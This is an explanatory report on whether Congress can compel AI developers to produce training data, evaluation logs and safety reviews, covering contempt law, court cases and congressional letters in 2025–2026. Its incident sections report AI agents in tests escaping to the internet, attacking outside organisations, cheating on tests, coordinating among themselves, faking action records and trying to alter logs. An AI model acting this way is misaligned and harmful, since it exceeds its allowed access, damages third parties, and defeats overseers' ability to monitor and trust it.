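# Contempt of Congress and AI Developers: Can Refusals to Produce Documents or Testify Be Enforced?

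## What contempt of Congress is

Contempt of Congress is obstructing the work of the United States Congress or one of its committees. The first man the House of Representatives punished for it, in 1796, had tried to bribe its members. According to the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff that serves Congress, the charge in recent decades has most often followed a refusal to comply with a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or produce documents. Congress can respond by asking prosecutors to bring charges or by suing for a court order. It can also arrest the person on its own authority, though it has not done so in modern times.

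Contempt of Congress matters for AI developers, the companies that train and release large AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), because they hold the evidence about their own products. They assemble the training data, run the tests, store the evaluation logs (records of what a model did during those tests), and write the internal safety reviews that assess a model's risks or reconstruct an incident. No federal agency keeps a full copy of this material. Congressional committees have been asking developers questions since 2025, and a committee that wants to compare a company's public account with its internal files has to get those files from the company, which may call them trade secrets.

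### From a letter to a finding of contempt

An inquiry usually begins with a letter from the chair of a committee, who belongs to the majority party. The letter asks the company for documents or a witness by a set date. A company does not break the law by declining to answer it.

If the answers don't satisfy the committee, it can issue a subpoena, which turns its request into a legal duty. Each chamber delegates this power to its committees, whose own rules determine who may use it. *Congressional Subpoenas* (Armstrong, Hariharan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm Holland & Knight, reports that some committees let the chair act alone, some require the agreement of the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party), and some require a majority vote of the committee. Most House committees let the chair decide. Many of these also require the chair to consult or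 notify the ranking member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*, but this doesn't give the minority a veto.

The recipient of a subpoena may comply, negotiate or refuse. A recipient with objections sends them to the committee, which rules on them itself. No judge takes part at this stage, and often none does until the chamber has voted.

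If the refusal stands, the committee votes on whether to recommend contempt to the full chamber. The recommendation has no legal force of its own. The federal statute on referring cases to prosecutors does not expressly require a vote of the full House or Senate, but both chambers have long held one, and at least one court has treated the vote as necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025).

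That review includes the case of Ralph de la Torre, then chief executive of Steward Health Care, a private hospital company. In July 2024 a Senate committee subpoenaed him to testify about harm to patients and staff that it blamed on the company's mismanagement. His lawyers asked for a postponement because Steward was in bankruptcy proceedings, and accused the committee of prejudging him. The chairman and the ranking member overruled the objections. De la Torre did not attend the hearing, and on 19 September, eight weeks after the subpoena, the committee approved one resolution for a criminal prosecution and another for a civil lawsuit. The full Senate then voted unanimously to hold him in contempt.

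The House Oversight Committee moved more slowly against Hillary Clinton, the former Secretary of State, whom it wanted to question about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to the committee's *House Report 119-469* (2026), it subpoenaed her on 5 August 2025 and negotiated for more than five months before she refused to appear on 14 January 2026. A week later the committee voted for contempt. The resolution it drafted for the House would have found Clinton in contempt and directed the Speaker to certify the committee's report to the US attorney in Washington and take any other appropriate action to enforce the subpoena. After the committee's vote, the full House still had to approve the resolution, according to Axios' *House Oversight holds Clintons in contempt of Congress in Epstein probe* (2026).

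Many contempt cases never reach prosecution. The Congressional Research Service found that House committees in the 2023–2024 Congress recommended contempt against three people, but the full House never voted on them. The House did vote to refer a fourth, Attorney General Merrick Garland, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

### A power the Constitution does not mention

The Constitution gives Congress "all legislative powers" of the federal government and allows each chamber to punish its own members. No clause lets either chamber summon outsiders, demand their papers or punish them for refusing.

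Early members of Congress disagreed about whether it had the power to hold people in contempt. In 1800 the Senate ordered William Duane, a newspaper editor, to answer for an article about it, and held him in contempt when he failed to appear. According to the Congressional Research Service, most senators in the debate that followed held that any public body has a right to protect itself from disruption. The minority replied that Congress has only the powers the Constitution grants, and that it should pass a statute if its proceedings needed protection. In 1821, in *Anderson v. Dunn*, the Supreme Court sided with the broader view in the case of a man accused of attempted bribery. That case did not involve forcing a private citizen to supply information for a future law, and the Court did not squarely decide whether Congress could do that until *McGrain v. Daugherty* in 1927.

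The case came out of the Teapot Dome scandal, in which oil men had bribed a cabinet member for leases on government oil land. Senators accused Attorney General Harry M. Daugherty of failing to prosecute the people involved, as well as violators of the antitrust laws. In 1924 the Senate appointed a five-member committee to investigate how he ran the Justice Department. The committee wanted to question his brother, Mally S. Daugherty, who ran a bank in the town of Washington Court House, Ohio. Its first subpoena ordered him to testify and to bring the bank's deposit ledgers since November 1920 and the records of any account with withdrawals of $25,000 or more. He did not appear. A second subpoena required only his testimony, but he ignored that too and gave no excuse either time.

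The Senate ordered his arrest. John J. McGrain, a deputy to the Senate's sergeant at arms (the officer who enforces its orders), took Daugherty into custody in Cincinnati to bring him before the Senate. Daugherty asked the federal court there for a writ of habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to justify a detention, and the court freed him. The court reasoned that the Senate was putting the former Attorney General on trial, and that trials belong in the courts. McGrain appealed directly to the Supreme Court.

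The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without a dissent. Justice Willis Van Devanter, writing for the Court, had to decide whether either chamber may compel a private individual to testify to help it legislate, and whether the Senate had sought testimony for that purpose.

Van Devanter relied partly on past practice. The British Parliament and the colonial legislatures had compelled witnesses to testify. In 1792 the House authorized a committee to send for people and papers about a military expedition, and James Madison and four others who had helped write the Constitution voted for the inquiry. In 1860 the Senate voted 44 to 10 to jail Thaddeus Hyatt for refusing to testify about John Brown's raid on Harpers Ferry. Van Devanter thought that such a long practice should settle the Constitution's meaning if the text left any doubt.

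Van Devanter concluded that the Constitution's grant of legislative power includes the power to compel information, and committees still cite his reasoning. He reasoned that a legislature cannot legislate "wisely or effectively" without information about the conditions it means to change, and that it often has to get this information from others. Experience had shown that requests often fail and that volunteered information is not always accurate or complete, so some means of compulsion is essential. He called the power of inquiry, together with the process to enforce it, "an essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function."

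He responded to the warning that Congress might abuse such a power by saying that the power to pass laws could be abused too. But neither chamber has a general power to inquire into private affairs, and a witness may rightfully refuse when the committee exceeds its authority or asks questions unrelated to its subject.

The resolution opening the Senate's investigation did not mention legislation, but the court presumed a legislative purpose. Congress regulates and funds the Justice Department, so it could pass a law on the subject, and the testimony could help it write one. It did not matter that the inquiry might also expose a crime.

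The argument from missing information applies well to AI developers, which hold nearly all the records of how their models behave. The facts of *McGrain* are less similar, because the Senate was investigating a government department and Daugherty was a witness. A committee that subpoenas a developer may be investigating the company itself, which is closer to the private affairs that the court told Congress to leave alone. The court also decided nothing about documents, because the arrest warrant sought only Daugherty's testimony and the bank's ledgers were no longer in dispute. Courts have since upheld the power to compel records, as Armstrong and colleagues note, and a committee that wants training data or evaluation logs will depend more on those later rulings than on *McGrain*.

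### Punishing and coercing

Without some way to compel compliance or deter defiance, a congressional subpoena would be only a formal request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities*. Congress has three ways to enforce its subpoenas, and each relies on a different branch of government.

The executive branch handles criminal prosecution. The chamber votes to hold a person in contempt and sends the case to the Justice Department, which is called a criminal referral. Prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges. On conviction, the punishment for the refusal is one to twelve months in jail and a fine of up to $100,000.

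In civil enforcement, a chamber, or a committee acting with its authority, asks a federal judge to declare the subpoena valid and order the recipient to obey. Anyone who defies that order is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose sanctions, including jail, until the person complies.

In inherent contempt, the chamber's sergeant at arms arrests the person, its members hold the trial, and the chamber can keep the person in custody until he or she complies or the session ends. Congress mostly used this power to compel compliance, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty, and has since stopped using it.

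A judge can jail a person either to coerce compliance or to punish a refusal. Suppose a committee subpoenas a test report from an executive, and she refuses to produce it. A judge who jails her to coerce her will release her when she produces the report. But if the judge sentences her to three months for refusing, producing the report on the third day doesn't end the sentence, and she can serve all three months without ever producing it.

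A committee that needs the document therefore has reason to prefer coercion, although fear of prosecution may persuade a witness to comply before any trial. A chamber can also do both, referring a case to prosecutors and suing over the same subpoena. Garvey (2021) told a House subcommittee that Congress has done either only infrequently. Lawmakers have been more willing to use contempt in recent years, according to PBS's *House committee votes to hold Clintons in contempt of Congress*.

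### How the House and the Senate differ

The Senate has a stronger legal basis than the House for suing to enforce subpoenas. A statute authorizes the federal district court in Washington to hear the Senate's suits against private parties, and another requires the full Senate to approve each suit before its lawyers file. The House has no such statute and relies on judicial decisions instead. The Congressional Research Service explains that the same court has accepted suits by House committees when the full House authorized them.

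The end of a Congress also affects the two chambers differently. Every House seat is up for election every two years, so each election produces a new House. Only a third of Senate seats are up at a time, so lawyers regard the Senate as a continuing body. For that reason, the Supreme Court held in *McGrain* that the Senate could still revive its committee and question Daugherty, even though the Congress that had ordered the investigation had ended in March 1925, almost two years before the ruling. The court added that the rule might be different for the House.

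Some later decisions suggest that House subpoenas expire with the Congress that issued them. House rules allow a lawsuit to carry over to the next Congress, and in recent practice the new House has reissued the subpoena so that a court will not dismiss the case as moot. A criminal referral that has already reached the Justice Department should survive, because the executive branch is then responsible for it. The present House ends on 3 January 2027. If an AI developer has not obeyed a House subpoena by then, the new House will probably have to reissue it before enforcing it.

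## What Congress has asked AI developers for since 2025

Since January 2025, Congress has asked AI developers for information mostly by letter. The known subpoenas all came from the House Judiciary Committee and concerned the companies' dealings with governments over online speech. None of them sought training data, evaluation logs or internal safety reviews. Members of Congress requested evaluation logs by letter in August 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers during tests. Neither company released the logs. Neither chamber has held an AI developer in contempt.

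### Subpoenas and letters about speech

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, sent the first subpoenas in late February 2025. They went to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X Corp., and sought each company's communications with foreign governments about complying with censorship laws and orders, according to the committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025). Several of these companies build large AI models, but the subpoenas concerned online content in general.

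On 13 March 2025 Jordan sent letters to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, asking for their documents and communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. He wanted to know whether officials had coerced AI companies or colluded with them, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Engadget reported in *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* that the request covered the five years to 20 January 2025, but it mistakenly called the letters subpoenas. *Letters*, the House Judiciary Committee's list of its correspondence, labels the February demands as subpoenas and the March ones as letters. Through July 2026 the list has no later subpoena to any of the 16 on this subject,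 but it is incomplete, since it also lacks a subpoena that OpenAI certainly received.

That subpoena is dated 5 November 2025. Jordan demanded OpenAI's communications with foreign governments about content moderation decisions, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025). In the accompanying letter, he argued that rules in places such as the European Union, Britain and Brazil could limit what Americans say on AI platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). As described, the subpoena would cover a safety review only if OpenAI had discussed the review with a foreign government in connection with content moderation decisions.

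Jordan sent follow-up letters on 16 March 2026 to ten companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. He reminded them that the subpoenas were "continuing in nature", so they covered new messages as well as old ones. Press reports had described European officials moving their conversations to an encrypted app that deletes messages automatically, and Jordan wanted the companies to preserve their own records of those conversations. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), the companies had by then produced thousands of internal documents and communications with European authorities. The committee gave no figures for individual companies, so OpenAI's share is unknown.

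The committee also said that the subpoenas allow companies to disclose documents "without interference by foreign governments." A company that doesn't mind disclosing documents may welcome an order to do so, since the order protects it from complaints elsewhere. The thousands of documents are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat a subpoena for records it wanted to withhold.

Jordan has threatened contempt in other inquiries. The House Judiciary Committee lists threats in 2026 against ActBlue, a fundraising platform for Democrats, and the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group. It lists none against an AI developer, although Jordan threatened Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with contempt in 2023.

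### Chatbots, the military, elections and money

In December 2025, Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford and Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Chris Coons wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and two makers of companion chatbots, Luka and Character.AI, about the risks chatbots pose to minors. The senators cited reports that chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts and self-harm among children, and demanded more transparency about the risks, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025).

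Other groups of members wrote about their own concerns in the first half of 2026:

- On 25 March Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and five colleagues asked six AI companies about their work for the Defense Department. They wanted to know the rules for the department's use of the technology and the companies' internal controls against misuse, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (2026). The department had been in a dispute with Anthropic over using its models without restrictions.
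- On 13 May a joint letter from the Office of Rep. Lawler (2026) asked AI companies how they correct a model's factual errors about candidates. It also sought a written commitment not to down-rank official campaign websites.
- On 4 June House members wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about reports linking their chatbots to shootings and suicides, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026).

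A letter of 8 May 2026 carried more weight because James Comer, the Republican who signed it, chaired the House Oversight Committee, which could follow it with a subpoena. The committee was investigating whether nonprofits' investments in startups were inflating the value of companies in which the nonprofits' executives held stakes (House Oversight Committee, 2026). Comer's main example was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had personally invested $375 million. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

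OpenAI's board had reportedly created an audit committee to review such conflicts after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, but had disclosed no details. Comer asked for a briefing from a senior legal officer who oversaw that committee. He also asked for all documents and communications about it since 2015 and for the company's conflict-of-interest policies. The deadline was 22 May.

Comer wrote that the results would inform possible legislation, which is the kind of purpose a subpoena needs. He also cited the House rule that lets his committee investigate "any matter" at "any time." But he only requested the material, and there is no public sign that OpenAI supplied it or that Comer followed up with a subpoena.

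### The break-ins of 2026

Congress's requests about safety became much more specific after July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder, which it suspected was an autonomous AI agent, had entered its production systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own.

OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test with lowered guardrails on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The models searched for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They used a previously unknown software vulnerability to reach the internet and then attacked Hugging Face, which might have held the answers, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

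On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The earliest was from April. Its models had been working in a test environment run by a contractor, Irregular. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected, and they entered the systems of three real organizations. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August.

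No regulator caught any of these incidents. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its own systems, but the developers supplied most of the account of what their models had done and why.

Some of the first contacts were informal. Altman was due to meet Senator Warner in the last week of July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). The House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity made the first committee request in a letter dated 31 July and announced on 3 August. Its Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing on how the models had overcome the company's controls and why it had failed to notice in real time. The letter requested no documents and asked for the briefing as soon as possible, without setting a date (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026, *Ogles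 and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*). It is not public whether OpenAI gave the briefing.

### The request for logs

On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Doris Matsui of California led two longer letters. Twenty-nine House members signed the letter to OpenAI, which contained 23 numbered questions, and 22 signed the letter to Anthropic, which contained 17. The members asked each company to publicly release its logs of the incidents and to answer by 24 August.

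The members wanted to see the instructions given to the models, the scoring incentives, and the models' reasoning traces (the text a model writes as it works through a task). They asked each company how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized boundary. They also asked OpenAI how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework (the company's safety policy), who had made that decision, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. A committee investigating the incidents by subpoena would probably start by asking for much the same information.

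One question to Anthropic shows why the members cared about the underlying records. Anthropic had attributed its incidents to operational failures rather than misalignment, because the models wrongly believed that the internet they had reached was a simulation. The members noted that the published evidence for this explanation seemed to be the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what actually drives a model's behavior. The members therefore asked, in the letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), whether Anthropic had tested the explanation in other ways, such as rerunning the tests under changed conditions or examining the models' internal activity.

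The members could not compel an answer because they belonged to the minority party, which cannot issue a subpoena or convene a hearing on its own. In a third letter that day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings immediately, writing that "the CEOs of the largest AI companies should answer questions under oath." The Next Web pointed out that Johnson had met Altman in June and afterwards described a "light touch" approach to AI rules. There is no public sign that he arranged the hearings.

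The letters also asked for more than a subpoena normally would, because the members wanted the logs released to the public, not just to a committee. A developer may have objected to publishing security details but been willing to show them to a committee in private, so the refusals don't show how either company would answer a subpoena.

### What the companies sent back

Anthropic answered on 24 August, the day of the deadline, and OpenAI a week later. Both gave some information but did not release their logs, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Casar told both companies on 2 September that their responses were "insufficient" and gave them until 15 September to complete them.

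OpenAI had referred him largely to already public material, including a conference presentation, a blog post, and assessments by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. This material showed that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter the logs. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the tests continued.

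Casar (2026) objected that OpenAI had picked the investigators itself and given them only six days of supervised access. They had not seen all of the models' output, and they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' first breach of OpenAI's internet boundary, on 26 May. OpenAI's reply mentioned earlier activities in May and June in a footnote but did not describe or count them. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI told the members it was building automated shutdown capabilities.

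Anthropic's reply disclosed that one of its models, Mythos 5, had recognized that publishing the malicious package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic did not say how often its models had acted outside their boundaries in the past year, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. It told the members that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the three incidents. Casar (2026) answered that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim without the logs.

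On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, but they denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the members asked 11 sets of questions, with answers due on 13 November, and wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models on hold until independent oversight was in place.

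The October letter also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The August letter had asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had given such a warning, but the members wrote that OpenAI's reply did not mention these employees. This is the clearest case in the record where a subpoena might have mattered, because a demand for the internal messages would have covered the warnings whether or not OpenAI mentioned them.

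### Altman declines a Senate invitation

Senators of both parties also sent OpenAI separate queries (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The most important came from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, because he chaired a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In early September he sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident and asked for answers by 1 October. He called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behavior (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). "The American people deserve to know the details of what went on," he wrote (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026).

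Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Hawley said he had invited Altman to testify and Altman had declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Altman was free to decline, and there is no public sign that Hawley then subpoenaed him.

The senators instead heard about OpenAI's tests from Chris Painter, the president of METR. He testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation and that those on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it. METR learned this from an investigation whose length and scope OpenAI controlled, so the testimony did not give Congress an independent view of the logs. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many incidents.

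In October the Democratic leaders of several House committees wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They asked the companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The House cybersecurity subcommittee has scheduled a hearing on advanced AI for 10 December, but the witness list in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* includes nobody from an AI developer.

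### Who can issue subpoenas from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over the committees and their subpoena power when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Until then they can send letters and ask companies to preserve records. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) says subpoenas are likely early in the year, once the committees have organized and adopted their rules. The law firm also expects Democrats to be selective about going to court, because enforcement is difficult and both sides usually prefer to negotiate.

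On election night, Robert Garcia of California, the incoming chairman of the House Oversight Committee, said "Lawyer up." Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, posted "Subpoenas." Neither remark was specifically about AI. Jamie Raskin of Maryland is in line to replace Jordan at House Judiciary, and Zoe Lofgren of California, who co-wrote the October letter, is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee. Casar repeated after the election that AI executives should testify under oath, but the Progressive Caucus is not a committee and cannot subpoena anyone. He sits on the Oversight Committee, however, so Garcia could take up his questions.

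Democrats also plan closer scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic, AsiaOne reported. But some of their most definite promises concern Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI developers use. Hakeem Jeffries, the Speaker-designate, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation into business malfeasance by NVIDIA." Senator Elizabeth Warren said the company's executives and board "still owe Congress answers" about export controls, and Kim called for chief executive Jensen Huang to testify under oath. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) collected these statements in late November in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. An inquiry into chip exports would not require a developer's evaluation logs or safety reviews.

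Because of the change of control, Raskin would probably have to reissue Jordan's subpoena to OpenAI. The requests for logs were only letters, so a new chair who wants the logs will have to draft a subpoena.

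## What a congressional subpoena can demand from an AI developer

A committee can subpoena almost any record an AI developer already has, including evaluation logs and internal safety reviews, if the record bears on a subject Congress could legislate on. It probably can't order the company to run a new test or to give congressional staff access to a running model. Courts do not seem to have decided whether a committee can demand a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves.

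Armstrong and colleagues list five conditions for an enforceable subpoena. The committee must follow its own rules in issuing it, clearly identify what it wants, and allow a reasonable time to comply. It must also have a valid legislative purpose and ask for no more than that purpose reasonably requires. To convict someone of contempt, courts also require that the material be pertinent to the inquiry.

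Suppose that in 2027 a House committee demands the evaluation logs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was testing when its models broke into Hugging Face.

### Authority

House rules let committees demand "books, records, correspondence, memoranda, papers, and documents," according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* notes that every standing committee in both chambers has subpoena power, but each must keep to the subjects its chamber assigns it and follow its own procedures. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court reversed a contempt conviction because a committee had broken its own rule on when to consider questioning a witness in private. A witness could raise the same objection if a chair issued a subpoena in January 2027 before the committee had adopted its rules.

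Several House committees, including Science, Homeland Security and Oversight, could claim the GPT-5.6 Sol logs. The Senate may also create a new committee. On 19 November 2026, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates for majority leader asking them to consider a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

The Senate would have to define a new AI committee's subject carefully. Much of the relevant law comes from cases involving the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged Communists. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court complained that the committee's charter was so broad that no court could tell whether a given question served a legislative purpose. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court accepted the committee's authority under the same charter because the House had renewed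 and funded the committee for two decades, knowing what it investigated. A new AI committee would have no such history to clarify a vague charter.

### Legislative purpose

The Court said in *Barenblatt* that Congress may investigate any subject on which it could legislate or spend money. OpenAI sells its models across the country, so Congress could regulate how the company tests them. Members have already suggested possible laws. Hickenlooper wants rules to support outside evaluation of AI models, and would consider banning systems that improve themselves without human control. In their August letter to the Speaker, Casar and colleagues wanted to find out "the types of regulation required" to prevent more break-ins.

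To resist a subpoena, OpenAI could point out that the members' letter to Altman, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar published, also called for an investigation into "OpenAI's culpability." The Supreme Court warned in *Watkins* that Congress is not "a law enforcement or trial agency" and may not expose private affairs merely for the sake of exposure.

A legislative purpose is usually enough, however, even if the committee also has another one. The oil executive Harry Sinclair refused to answer a Senate committee's questions during the Teapot Dome investigation because the government was suing his company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1929. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court accepted that Congress cannot compel testimony to help a lawsuit, but held that it can seek information for its own work even if a litigant might also find it useful. Courts also do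 not usually examine members' private motives. A committee that wants the logs would still do better to describe the law it is considering and not try to establish OpenAI's guilt.

### Pertinence

John Watkins, an organizer for the United Automobile Workers, testified before a subcommittee of the Un-American Activities Committee in April 1954. He spoke freely about his own past cooperation with the Communist Party and offered to identify people he believed were still members, but he would not discuss people he believed had left. A court convicted him of contempt, fined him $100 and gave him a suspended one-year sentence.

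The Supreme Court reversed Watkins's conviction because the subcommittee had never made clear what it was investigating. The government argued that the subject was Communist infiltration of labor unions, but seven of the 30 people the subcommittee asked Watkins about had no connection with organized labor. When Watkins objected, the chairman replied that the subject was "subversion and subversive propaganda," which was too vague for him to judge whether the questions were relevant. Chief Justice Earl Warren held that when a witness objects, a committee must state what it is investigating and explain how its questions relate to that subject, unless the subject is already beyond dispute. The witness needs this explanation because he must decide at once whether to answer, and an honest mistake about a question's relevance is no defense.

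Lloyd Barenblatt, a former psychology instructor at Vassar College, made a similar argument and lost. He had refused to tell a subcommittee whether he was or had ever been a Communist. The subcommittee had announced that it was investigating Communist infiltration of education, so the question's relevance was plain. His memorandum of constitutional objections mentioned pertinence only as something he "might wish" to challenge, and the Court did not count this as an objection. He received six months in prison and a $250 fine.

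The U.S. Supreme Court decided later cases by making the same comparison between the announced subject and the questions. In 1961 it set aside the conviction of Bernhard Deutch, a former Cornell graduate student, because prosecutors had not proved that questions about Communists at Cornell were pertinent to the inquiry. The same year it upheld Frank Wilkinson's conviction. It found that the subcommittee had told him why its question was pertinent and had reason to think he knew something useful, so the subcommittee had not summoned him in an "indiscriminate dragnet."

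A committee could meet this test for the GPT-5.6 Sol logs with a cover letter stating that it is investigating how AI models escape from test environments and whether the law should set standards for containing them. The instructions and scoring rules would help show whether the evaluation rewarded cheating. The models' written reasoning might help explain why they attacked Hugging Face, and the monitoring alerts would show when employees could have stopped them. The same letter would not easily justify a demand for the model's scores on chemistry problems. If OpenAI thought a request was irrelevant, it would have to object on that ground specifically, since Barenblatt's general objection was not enough.

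### Scope

The condition that a subpoena be no broader than reasonably necessary comes from *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), in which House committees sought a sitting president's financial records. Private recipients have had less protection. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Un-American Activities Committee demanded all of the Civil Rights Congress's records on its organization, affiliations and money. The Supreme Court upheld an officer's conviction for refusing to produce them, reasoning that a broad inquiry justified a broad demand. OpenAI could not rely on a court to reject a request for every log of GPT-5.6 Sol, although a committee would gain little from asking for so much.

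The committee may find it harder to name the model than to limit the request. In August the members told Altman that public reporting left it unclear whether the break-in involved two models or two versions of one. A subpoena that named only GPT-5.6 Sol could miss the unreleased model. The committee could avoid this by asking for the logs of every test, between two dates, in which any model reached the internet without permission.

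### The three kinds of records

**Training data** is the material a model learns from, including web pages, books, code and examples written by contractors. It is by far the largest of the three. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. At about four characters each, that is roughly 60 terabytes of text, far more than a committee's staff could read.

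A committee would learn more from the company's lists of sources, its licenses and its rules for filtering the data. In a May 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. Lawler, members of Congress asked AI companies which "specific data sources" they used for training and refining their models. Developers store the data on their own or rented servers, and suppliers often keep copies of what they sold. But a developer may discard data it no longer uses. OpenAI deleted two collections of books in 2022, after using them to train earlier models, according to court filings in the copyright suits against it.

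**Evaluation logs** are usually files that record each step of a test. They can include the instructions, the model's reasoning, the commands it ran, the results and the final score. Separate system logs record network traffic and security alerts. The log of a single test may fill a few pages or many thousands. Anthropic had to search the records of more than 140,000 tests to find its three incidents.

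No general federal rule sets how long developers must keep these logs. Anthropic kept the records of an April incident at least until July, when it reviewed its tests. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with its logs, so a committee would want system logs, ideally from a system the agents could not reach, as well as the agents' own account.

**Internal safety reviews** are much smaller. They may consist of a risk assessment, slides for executives, meeting minutes and the messages in which employees argued about the decision. The developer holds most of them, though directors and outside lawyers may have copies. Companies have reasons to keep the formal documents for years, but the messages may disappear quickly if employees used an app that deletes them.

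These reviews may be the most useful of the three for judging a company's decisions. According to the members' August letter to Altman, OpenAI released a model in February 2026 that it rated high risk for cybersecurity, but left out the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework prescribed. The company reasoned that the model could not act independently over long periods, but acknowledged that same month that it lacked robust tests for this ability. The evaluation logs might show how the model behaved, but only the internal review could show who accepted that reasoning and on what evidence.

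### "Produce papers"

A subpoena for documents covers existing records that the recipient possesses or has a right to obtain. OpenAI could not withhold a log just because it was stored on a rented server. It would also have to search its databases and export the matching entries, but it would not have to create new evidence. If Anthropic has done the reruns that the members asked about in August, a committee could subpoena the results. Otherwise, the committee could summon an engineer to testify about what a rerun might show, but it could not force the company to do a rerun.

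Access to a running model raises the same problem. A party to a federal lawsuit can ask to inspect, test or sample the other side's records and objects, but neither the House's subpoena rule nor the contempt statute has a comparable provision.

The weights are harder to classify because they are existing files under the developer's control. The contempt statute, the U.S. Code's *Refusal of witness to testify or produce papers* (2024), punishes anyone Congress has summoned "to produce papers" who willfully fails to do so. The wording dates from 1857, and Congress reenacted it unchanged in 1938. A companion provision on referring cases to prosecutors, the U.S. Code's *Certification of failure to testify or produce; grand jury action* (2024), covers "books, papers, records, or documents."

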